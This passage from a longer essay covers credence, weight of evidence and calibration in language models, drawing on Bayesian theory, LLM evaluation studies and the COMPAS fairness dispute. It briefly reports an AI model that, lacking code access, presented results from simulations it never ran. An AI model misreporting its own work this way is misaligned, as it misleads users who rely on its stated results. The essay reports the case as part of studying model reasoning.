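A classifier's predictions also depend on a reference class, which is the set of cases it treats as similar. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. The researchers' rule based that probability only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not mention the rule. The models' measured errors were smaller when the researchers instead calculated the correct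 answer from which particular features were present. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have come from a different but defensible choice of reference class.

### How much evidence stands behind a number

One person has seen a coin land heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and another has seen 700 heads in 1,000. Both may give a credence of about 0.7 to heads on the next toss, but the second person has far more evidence, which the economist John Maynard Keynes called a greater *weight* of evidence. New evidence therefore changes the second person's credence less. If both started with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, ten tails in a row would lower the first person's credence from 0.67 to 0.36 and the second person's from 0.70 to 0.69.

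Li and colleagues used this effect to measure weight in language models. They gave a model *n* tosses, then *m* new ones, and varied the share of heads in each set. If *a* is how strongly the final estimate depends on the old share, and *S* is how strongly it depends on the new share, the weight of the old evidence is

*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*.

For an ideal Bayesian with an even prior, this equals *n*. For example, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones give *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so *w* = 64.

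The nine open models the researchers tested, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, did much worse. When the prompt listed 64 tosses one by one, the models gave them the weight of 20 to 53 tosses. When it gave only the totals, which are equally informative, the weight ranged from 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In one comparison, the researchers matched cases in which the list and the totals led to the same current estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. The estimates moved apart in five of six models.

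Three of the models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning first. They recorded the counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total, giving the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 whether they were presented as a list or as totals. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list. Li and colleagues infer that the open models don't keep a count of their evidence but re-estimate it from the text each time. This matters for assistants that replace a long conversation with a summary, because the summary can preserve a credence but change how easily later evidence overturns it.

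Some philosophers argue that thin evidence calls for an *imprecise credence*, a range such as 0.4 to 0.9. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias might both give 0.5 to heads, and a range for the second person would show that they know less about the coin. A doctor might also respond differently to a risk of "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6" than to a risk of 0.3, perhaps by ordering another test.

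Defenders of precise credences reply that a Bayesian already represents the weight of evidence by spreading credence over the coin's possible biases. With an even prior, the standard deviation of that spread is 0.13 after 10 tosses and 0.014 after 1,000. Ranges can also prevent learning, because no finite number of tosses can narrow a range that starts out including every possible prior.

Another objection is that no scoring rule can reward honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a rule penalises the range 0.4 to 0.8 by 0.3 whether or not the event happens. A forecaster would do better by reporting 0.5, which has a Brier penalty of 0.25 either way. If the range's penalty is 0.2 either way, a forecaster whose credence is exactly 0.5 does better by dishonestly reporting the range. If it is 0.25, the range and 0.5 tie. A similar problem arises when the range's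 penalty depends on whether the event happens. Either some single number does at least as well whatever happens, or some forecaster with a precise credence can expect a better score from reporting the range.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that someone who cares only about accuracy must reject any requirement to have imprecise credences. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, had already proved that no single-number score is strictly proper for ranges of probabilities, where a strictly proper score makes the honest range the uniquely best report. They offer a rule that ranks reports by one score and breaks ties with another. In machine learning, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reached a similar negative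 result for models that output a distribution over probabilities.

These results do not show that ranges are irrational. Schoenfield concludes that if thin evidence requires or permits a range, rationality involves more than the pursuit of accuracy. In practice, developers cannot expect a model to learn honest ranges just from having its forecasts scored against outcomes. They can still test the weight of the evidence behind an estimate as Li and colleagues did, by adding evidence and measuring how far the estimate moves.

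### Why no finite system is fully coherent

The laws of probability also require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. But a person can understand a mathematical claim perfectly without knowing whether it is true. No one has calculated the 10^100th digit of pi, so a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 looks sensible. Yet mathematics already determines the digit, so a fully coherent reasoner's credence would be 0 or 1.

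No computer program can fully meet this demand, however large the model or long its training. Suppose a program could calculate coherent credences for all statements of arithmetic, with a credence of 1 in each axiom. One could then go through the statements in order, accepting either the statement or its negation, whichever had enough probability given the choices so far. This would produce a computable, consistent theory that settled every question in arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, rules out.

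*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard that a program can meet. It treats credences as prices in a market for mathematical claims, where a share in a claim is worth a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A *logical inductor* sets prices so that no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. This standard is weaker than the Dutch book requirement because it allows prices to be incoherent at a given time.

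Such a system's credences converge and become coherent in the limit. It learns to assign high probability to provable claims that follow a pattern before it has found the proofs, and it gives each possible value of a digit of pi a probability near 0.1 if no efficient method can predict the digits. But the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is far too slow to use, and its long-run guarantees don't show that any particular credence is reasonable today.

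Many of the inconsistencies in language models are much easier to avoid, because the models can apply the rules of probability when they have their earlier answers in front of them. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related future events, such as a film scoring above different thresholds on a review site. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, they could construct Dutch books in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every model and type of error. When they asked about all the events in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

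In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, models' estimates of a population's rate often differed from the weighted average of their estimates for its subgroups, although the two should be equal. Averaging the subgroup estimates worked better than asking about the whole population. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same question repeatedly, and their probabilities at first drifted in a way that a Bayesian's should not, since a model's own answers add no new information about the world.

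Training can reduce incoherence. In an early experiment, Betz and Richardson trained small models on an artificial language describing the order of 200 objects (*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, 2023). The models' credences were inconsistent at first, even though the training texts were consistent. Training the models further on texts they had generated themselves made their credences more coherent, and they then responded to new evidence roughly as conditionalisation requires.

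### Do language models update as Bayesians should?

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two older models questions with different kinds of accompanying text. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence rose from 0.925 with no text to 0.986 with a helpful passage, as it should. It fell below the no-text level when the passage contained false information (0.875) or was irrelevant (0.861), although irrelevant text should leave a credence unchanged. On school mathematics problems, false reasoning raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%.

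A weakness of this test is that Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer can change with the passage. A model that switches from "mitochondria" to "chloroplasts" after reading a misleading passage may report high confidence both times, even though its credence in "mitochondria" has fallen sharply. A test of conditionalisation needs to follow the model's credence in one hypothesis throughout.

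*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models updated more consistently, as measured by the coherence between their priors, likelihoods and posteriors. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also compared models' posteriors with those implied by the models' own priors and likelihoods, and found inconsistencies. Such tests don't require anyone to decide which prior is right, but a model can pass them even if its likelihoods are badly wrong.

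Filbry and colleagues therefore added a test with a known correct answer. They invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and six possible experiments, and gave the model the prior and all the relevant probabilities. The model chose experiments, received results and reported a probability for each class. When run without reasoning, all five models reported probabilities that differed substantially from the correct posterior after a few experiments. These errors cut the rate of successful identification by at least 30% compared with a Bayesian program.

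The three newer models were almost exact when they could reason at length, and most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In a harder version, the correct posterior had no simple formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but, without a way to run code, reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. An old finding that a model "is not Bayesian" may therefore be weak evidence about the same model when it has time to reason and can run code.

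Models still make errors when inference is harder. Sun and colleagues found that several leading models, when reasoning, made no errors on tables with zero or one feature, but errors in their probabilities appeared at three and five features. Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters in *BayesBench*. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from a series of observations, but better inference did not reliably improve their predictions of what would happen next.

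Other failures concern the order of the evidence and the model's own earlier answers. A Bayesian given the same two pieces of evidence reaches the same posterior whichever comes first. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and order still mattered when the prompt told models to update as Bayesians. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B gave too much weight to advice that opposed their answer. They also kept an answer more often when they could see that they had given it, although having given an answer is not evidence that it is right.

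Developers can also train models to update better. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a model recommended one of three flights in each of five rounds and learned after each round which one the user preferred. One version trained on an ideal Bayesian's recommendations, including the mistaken ones, and another trained on the flights users preferred. The first agreed with the Bayesian 84% of the time and the second 69%, where chance would give 33%.

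The model trained on the Bayesian's answers would be expected to have some advantage, because the test measured agreement with the Bayesian. But the models also differed internally. The Bayesian's credences about the user's preferences were easier to decode from this model's internal states than from those of the model trained on true answers, and copying the decoded beliefs into the latter improved its recommendations. A plausible reason for the difference is that early in a conversation, the user's real choice depends on preferences that the evidence has not yet revealed. Training on true answers then rewards lucky guesses, whereas the Bayesian's answers reflect what the evidence supported at the time.

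### Weighing evidence by its source

A language model gets much of its evidence from what people say. Three documents that make the same claim may be independent, or they may all copy one press release. Suppose each report is right 65% of the time and the claim has a prior probability of 50%. Three independent reports in its favour raise that probability to about 86%, but three copies of one report raise it only to 65%.

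Many sets of reports are neither fully independent nor copies of one another. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) created cases in which two sources each issued three reports, and varied the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent ones. They then told models to count each source only once, a common remedy for double counting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases with independent reports, and their answers moved further from the correct posterior because they discarded good evidence. With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

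Who makes a claim can matter as well as how many people repeat it. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), researchers added a misleading note to questions that one model otherwise got wrong 0.9% of the time. A hedged note from another participant, placed after the answer options, raised the error rate to 6.6%. An assertive note from the session's organiser raised it to 49.9%, and adding a false explanation and moving the note before the question raised it to 90.0%. The opinion of someone in authority is some evidence, but the model had answered these questions almost perfectly without it.

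Some effects of source labels are small. According to *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated identical text about 0.10 points more reliable, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the prompt attributed it to the model itself. They still corrected every wrong answer in the matched comparisons, whichever label it carried.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism*, by the philosopher Michele Loi, focuses on political arguments. In a preregistered study, Loi attributed the same texts to different organisations and asked models to rate them from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. It gave a civil-rights argument 0.742 and 0.721 respectively. A general preference for one organisation would have produced similar gaps for both texts, so the effect of the source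 must depend on the argument.

The models' explanations suggest that they reacted when a source took an unexpected position, but not always in the same direction. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its rating of an argument for Germany's limit on public debt when the argument came from a Social Democrat, because the position seemed out of character. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit when the argument came from a fiscal conservative, because such a person must have had strong reasons to change position.

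Loi allows models to consider sources. Anyone can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but most claims depend partly on trust. Bayes' theorem shows why a surprising source can be especially informative. If a drug's manufacturer would warn of a side effect in 30% of cases where it exists and in 1% of cases where it does not, its warning multiplies the odds that the side effect exists by 30. If the corresponding figures for a competitor are 60% and 30%, its warning only doubles those odds. Loi adds that this reasoning applies only if the manufacturer really issued the warning and doing so carried a real cost.

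Loi faults models for merging three questions: whether the source made the argument, how credible the source is, and how good the argument is. Doubt about whether CODEPINK wrote a text is no reason to rate the text's reasoning lower. Loi therefore wants models to answer the questions separately and explain any connection between them. On this approach, a fixed rule such as "always credit people who argue against their own interests" would not be enough, because what people stand to lose by arguing this way varies from case to case. A Bayesian can agree, since those potential losses affect the likelihoods, but must then estimate them, which is difficult.

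### A ratio of confidence to evidence

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, proposes a direct measure of whether a model's confidence matches its evidence. The *confidence-evidence ratio* is

Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support],

where E stands for an expected value. The top line measures how firmly the model asserts something, judged by its hedges and qualifications, and the bottom line measures how well evidence supports it, judged for example by its overlap with authoritative documents. A ratio near 1 means that confidence and evidence are in proportion. A model that promises delivery of a package in three to five days without access to any shipping records would have a ratio far above 1.

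DeVilling presents the ratio as a guide to what training should reward, not as a ready-to-use measure, and acknowledges that nobody has a good way to calculate the denominator. The usefulness of measuring overlap with documents depends on the quality of the documents, and counting citations may reward padding. How well a model predicts a sentence shows how well the sentence fits the model's training text, not whether the sentence is justified.

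The ratio of confidence to support would have problems even if both were easy to measure. A confidence of 0.9 with support of 0.6 gives 1.5, and so does a confidence of 0.03 with support of 0.02, although the first is off by 30 percentage points and the second by one. If developers averaged over many answers before dividing, overconfidence in some could cancel underconfidence in others and leave a ratio of 1. A single figure for support also cannot distinguish 7 heads in 10 tosses from 700 in 1,000. At the clinic, where the prior and the test's error rates are known, comparing the model's credence with 15% is simpler.

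## Is it enough for a model to be calibrated?

The evidential standard is hard to apply because someone has to judge how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Calibration can be checked without that judgment. A hospital, for example, needs only the probability of illness that its model gave each patient and a record of which patients turned out to be ill. Experienced weather forecasters, who have worked with such checks for decades, are on the whole well calibrated.

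### Measuring calibration

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability a model gives in case *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability *v* that it gives,

E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*] = *v*.

The left side is the share of events that happen among the cases to which the model gives *v*.

Real models rarely satisfy this exactly. The usual measure of how far they fall short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and add up over the bins

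ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*f* − *c*|,

where *n* is the number of predictions in a bin, *N* is the total number, *f* is the share of the bin's events that happened and *c* is the bin's average probability. The earlier test-based hospital model gave 0.9 to 300 patients, of whom 80% had an infection, and 0.05 to 700, of whom 8.6% did. Its ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.036, or about 0.055.

The measured calibration error depends on how the predictions are binned, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose a model assigns a 0.62 probability of illness to 50 patients, of whom 78% are ill, and 0.78 to another 50, of whom 62% are ill. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.8, the average probability and the share of ill patients are both 0.70, so the measured error is zero.

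Without bins, the measure is unstable. If a model gives 0.4 to 100 patients and 40 are ill, its error is zero. If a change to the model moves the ill patients to 0.4001 and the others to 0.3999, the error jumps to 0.48, although the change is too small for a doctor to notice. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, survey newer measures that avoid such jumps. One roughly measures how far the predictions are from perfectly calibrated ones, and others measure what a decision-maker loses by relying on the predictions. They find that no measure yet has all the properties they want, which include stability, ease of estimation and usefulness beyond yes-or-no outcomes.

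### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose that 40 of 100 patients are ill. One model gives every patient a 0.4 probability of being ill. A second model uses a blood test and gives 0.7 to 50 patients, of whom 35 are ill, and 0.1 to the other 50, of whom 5 are ill. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.15) than the first (0.24).

The difference is easier to see if one splits the Brier score into three parts:

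Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

*Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the rate of illness among patients given that probability, and it is zero for both models. *Uncertainty* depends only on the overall rate of illness and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the rate of illness among patients given the same probability and the overall rate. It is zero for the first model, which puts everyone in one group. The second model's groups have rates of 0.7 and 0.1, each 0.3 from the overall rate, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

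Suppose a third model also uses an X-ray. Of the 50 patients with a positive blood test, 30 have changes on the X-ray, and 27 of those 30 are ill. Eight of the other 20 are ill. The third model gives patients in the first group a 0.9 probability of being ill and those in the second group 0.4.

| Information used | Probabilities given | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
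| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Blood test | 0.7, 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Blood test and X-ray | 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Three perfectly calibrated models can give a patient with a positive test and changes on the X-ray probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Calibration is relative to the information a model uses, so it cannot determine which credence the patient's doctor should adopt. An evidentialist would choose the one that takes the X-ray into account, because the X-ray is part of the doctor's evidence.

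Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, show that similar splits hold for every proper scoring rule, the family of penalties that includes the Brier score. They use the split to explain the limits of *recalibration*, the common practice of replacing each of a model's outputs with the frequency observed for that output. Recalibration would change the earlier hospital model's 0.9 to 0.80 and its 0.05 to 0.086, which improves its Brier score slightly, from 0.107 to 0.103. It cannot improve a model that gives everyone 0.4, because it cannot restore information the model has discarded.

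Combining calibrated models can also produce a model that isn't calibrated. Suppose two tests divide 400 patients into four groups of 100. The number of ill patients is 90 in the group with two positive tests, 50 in each group with one, and 10 in the group with none. One model uses only the first test and another uses only the second. Each gives a 0.7 probability of illness after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one, and is perfectly calibrated. But if we average the two models' outputs, patients with two positive tests get 0.7, when 90% of them are ill.

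### Calibration as the aim of forecasting

Some philosophers have nonetheless treated calibration as the aim of credences. Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, distinguishes whether a judgement is reasonable when it is made from whether later events vindicate it. One rainy day cannot vindicate an 80% forecast of rain, but a year of forecasts can be vindicated by matching how often it rained. In van Fraassen's view, calibration is to probabilities what truth is to a scientific theory. A good theory should also be informative, and the Brier score likewise rewards forecasts for being both informative and calibrated.

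Van Fraassen then argues that a set of credences is unreasonable if no possible outcome would vindicate it. Suppose someone gives a probability of one fifth to rain or snow today and one third to snow. Snow cannot fall on a third of such days if rain or snow falls on only a fifth of them, so no possible weather would make both numbers calibrated. Under suitable assumptions about which propositions belong together, credences can match some possible set of frequencies only if they obey the laws of probability. Unlike the Dutch book argument, this argument does not involve betting.

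The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) sets out several objections to calibration as the standard for credences. Suppose a coin lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the others. A credence of 0.001 that the first toss landed heads is perfectly calibrated, while a credence of 0.993 is not, even though it is closer to the truth. A defender of calibration can reply that credences should match frequencies rather than truth, but this is hard to accept when a doctor wants to know whether a particular patient is ill. The argument for calibration also depends on which cases count as similar, which brings back the reference class problem.

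Another objection is that the mere possibility of vindication is a strange requirement. Someone who takes a guaranteed £99 over a gamble that pays £100 or nothing gives up any chance of the best result, but few people would call that irrational.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of many days must be certain that the share of rainy days among them will settle at 30%. The same holds for any selection of those days that someone makes without knowing their weather in advance, such as the days after a storm.

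This certainty is awkward because if it rains on 60% of those days for ten years, the forecaster has to regard the record as a freak event. The record was already part of the evidence for the 30%, so the forecaster cannot consistently use it to adjust that figure. Dawid wondered whether some consistent forecaster could take full account of its own record and so never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can.

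Dawid thought the dilemma was harmless for a statistical system, such as one for medical diagnosis. Nobody regards such a system as infallible, and the people who run it will modify or discard it if its predictions conflict with what happens. A hospital can use calibration as an outside check to discover that a model's prior or likelihoods are wrong, even if the model updates perfectly on the evidence it receives.

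### Passing the test without knowing anything

A forecaster can be miscalibrated however carefully it reasons. If an opponent controls the weather and makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%, any forecaster who does not randomise will be badly miscalibrated. Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) shows that every forecaster who does not randomise is miscalibrated on typical sequences of weather, in a topological sense of "typical", even though a Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated.

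Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of events. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's rule and all past forecasts chooses the events, provided the opponent fixes each day's event before the forecaster makes that day's random choice.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. The game lasts a large, fixed number of days, and the forecaster can choose only among the probabilities 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k* and so on up to 1. The opponent chooses a sequence of wet and dry days. The forecaster chooses a rule for making each forecast from the weather so far, and the forecaster's penalty is the miscalibration part of the Brier score.

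Suppose first that the opponent has to announce a strategy in advance, which may involve chance. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain on each day, given the weather so far, and round it to the nearest multiple of 1/*k*. Over enough days, the frequency of rain after each forecast will almost certainly be close to the forecast, so the penalty will be small, and smaller still with a larger *k*.

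The minimax theorem of game theory covers finite games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. It implies that players who may randomise do no worse by choosing a strategy first than by choosing second. So even if the opponent announces nothing, a forecaster who knows no meteorology can use a random rule that keeps the expected penalty just as small against every sequence of weather.

A hospital model with fixed settings cannot use such a rule, because it doesn't learn one patient's result before assessing the next. But a model that gives everyone 0.4 is calibrated without one. Calibration achieved either way does not show that the forecaster knows anything about individual cases.

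Other tests have the same weakness. As Foster and Vohra recount, Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and reliably passes anyone who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. To get around this result, Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by quickly factoring large numbers, which is widely thought to be infeasible. A simpler remedy is to compare forecasters. Both the blood-test model and the flat model pass the calibration test, but the blood-test model's lower Brier score shows that it has information the flat model lacks.

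### Calibrated for whom?

Calibration is an average over the people a model assesses. Suppose the blood-test model gives 0.7 to 40 adults, 32 of whom are ill, and to 10 children, 3 of whom are ill. The model is perfectly calibrated for these 50 patients together, 35 of whom are ill. But an adult with this score has an 80% chance of being ill and a child has a 30% chance, so the 0.7 will badly mislead a parent who relies on it for their child.

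*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For every group *g* and every probability *v* that the model gives to members of *g*,

E[*y* | *p*(*x*) = *v*, *x* in *g*] = *v*.

The groups may overlap, so the collection could include children, women, and patients who have recently had surgery. A simple method is to find a group and a score where the stated probability is wrong by more than some tolerance, correct it there, and repeat. Each correction reduces the average squared error, so the process must end. In the example, changing the 0.7 to 0.8 for adults and to 0.3 for children improves the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13.

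Multicalibration is also harder for an uninformative model to satisfy. A model that gives everyone 0.4 fails if patients with a positive blood test count as a group. Gopalan and Hu explain that, with a rich enough collection of groups, a multicalibrated model does about as well as the best model in a benchmark set under many ways of scoring errors at once.

The amount of data limits how narrow the groups can be. The 30% rate among the ten children has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so correcting the model to match that rate could easily make it worse. As with reference classes, narrowing the groups eventually leaves a single patient and no frequency to match. Someone therefore has to choose the groups, and the model isn't guaranteed to be calibrated for a group that nobody thought to include.

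### Equal meaning or equal errors

A model can be calibrated within two groups and still have very different error rates in each. Suppose the blood-test model also assesses a second group of 100 patients, 16 of whom are ill. It gives 10 patients a score of 0.7, and 7 of them are ill. It gives the other 90 a score of 0.1, and 9 of them are ill. If doctors treat everyone with a score of 0.7, they miss 5 of the 40 ill patients in the first group (12.5%) but 9 of the 16 in the second (56%). They needlessly treat 25% of the healthy patients in the first group and 3.6% in the second.

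A dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, made this problem famous. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among defendants with no new offence on record, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

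Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with that rating, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct, and mathematicians soon showed that the conflict was unavoidable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan gave a proof in 2016 that needs only a little algebra. Let *b* be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who reoffend. Let *h* be the average score of those who reoffend and *l* the average score of those who do not. If the scores are calibrated within the group, the group's average score equals its base rate, so

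*bh* + (1 − *b*)*l* = *b*, and therefore *l* / (1 − *h*) = *b* / (1 − *b*).

Suppose that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders also have the same average score in both groups. Then the left side of the second equation is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, and the base rates are equal. If the base rates differ, scores that are calibrated within both groups cannot also have both of these averages equal across groups, unless the predictor is perfect and gives 1 to everyone who reoffends and 0 to everyone else.

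ProPublica's figures concerned ratings and not average scores, but Alexandra Chouldechova derived a similar result for ratings:

false alarm rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *r*) / *r* × (1 − miss rate),

where *r* is the share of people rated higher risk who do reoffend. If two groups have the same *r* and the same miss rate, the group with the higher base rate must have more false alarms. In Broward County the base rates were about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the formula reproduces ProPublica's false alarm rates to within rounding.

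The proof doesn't show which condition to give up. Without calibration within groups, a score of 0.7 corresponds to different risks for different groups, so a judge who wants to know a defendant's actual risk has to take race into account. If error rates are unequal, someone who will not reoffend is more likely to receive a harmful rating if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. Choosing between the conditions requires deciding how to distribute the harm from errors, which a standard for credences alone cannot settle.

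Calibration within groups does not rule out discrimination either. A developer could give the 0.7 and 0.1 scores to the first group of patients and 0.16 to everyone in the second. The scores would be calibrated in both groups, but nobody in the second group would reach the threshold for treatment, including the seven ill patients whom the blood test would have found. The outcome data can also be faulty. Court records show rearrests rather than new crimes, so if police watch one neighbourhood more closely, a score can be calibrated to arrests and still overstate how much crime the residents there commit.

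### When conditions change

A model that is well calibrated on past cases may not be on new ones. The classifier described earlier gave scores that were far too high at a clinic with a 1% base rate because they still reflected its hospital's 10% rate. A clinic that knows its own base rate can correct such scores with Bayes' theorem.

This kind of correction fails if the test itself behaves differently, for example because a new strain of the disease produces weaker results. The clinic then needs new outcome data. Multicalibration protects against changes in the proportions of the groups it covers. A model calibrated separately for adults and for children stays calibrated when the proportion of children rises, as long as nothing changes within either group.

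A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model assigns some patients a 70% chance of becoming seriously ill within a week, and doctors treat them so well that only 20% do. The model now looks badly overconfident. If developers retrain it on these results, it may assign similar patients a low risk, and doctors may not treat them.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before the training that turns them from text predictors into assistants, but that this training damages their calibration even when their accuracy improves. A calibration score from before this training is therefore weak evidence about the version that people use.

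### Why a calibrated text predictor produces falsehoods

One result seems to suggest that this loss of calibration is a good thing. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining creates pressure towards false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true. An earlier version of the result, in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not account for prompts or for answers such as "I don't know".

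Birthdays are the simplest example, because many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. About a fifth of further birthday facts would therefore concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text. A model that imitates its training text will often give a date for these people anyway, and a random guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

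Kalai and colleagues' general proof uses the model as a classifier that sorts valid statements from errors. The classifier is given an equal mixture of the two and labels a statement valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus a small term and minus δ, a measure of miscalibration. No classifier can tell true birthdays from false ones without information about them, so a model with a small δ must generate some falsehoods.

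Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements above that level and the total the training text gives them. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than a small ECE because it concerns only one threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions.

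The theorem does not explain every falsehood. It does not predict errors about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text and which models rarely get wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

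A model can avoid the false statements the theorem predicts by giving up calibration in this sense. One that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it predicts text very poorly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes a less drastic intervention that reduced false statements by shifting probability towards facts the model had learned well. Kalai and colleagues conclude that models trained as assistants "should be poorly calibrated".

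This conclusion does not conflict with the demand for calibrated credences, because the theorem is about how often a model produces a sentence, whereas a credence is about whether a claim is true. Suppose a user asks for the birthdays of 1,000 people, and the model has information about 800 of them. A pure text predictor that always supplies a date will give about 199 false ones. An assistant that declines to answer in the 200 cases where it lacks information will give none, although its answers will no longer match the frequencies in its training text. If the user then asks how likely it is that a particular one of those 200 people was born on 4 March, the assistant can still give a calibrated answer, "1 in 365".

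The text predictor's credence may have been fine as well. Its mistake was to assert a date that had a 1 in 365 chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that a model asked for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew the date, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement among the answers was a sign of low confidence, but a user who saw only one answer would have had no warning.

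Developers should therefore demand calibration in the probabilities a model gives to claims and in the confidence it reports to users, but not in how often an assistant produces particular sentences. The theorem does not justify the damage that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe, because the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options are about which answer is correct. An assistant can decline to guess birthdays and still keep those probabilities calibrated.

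## Does rewarding accuracy give a model the right credences?

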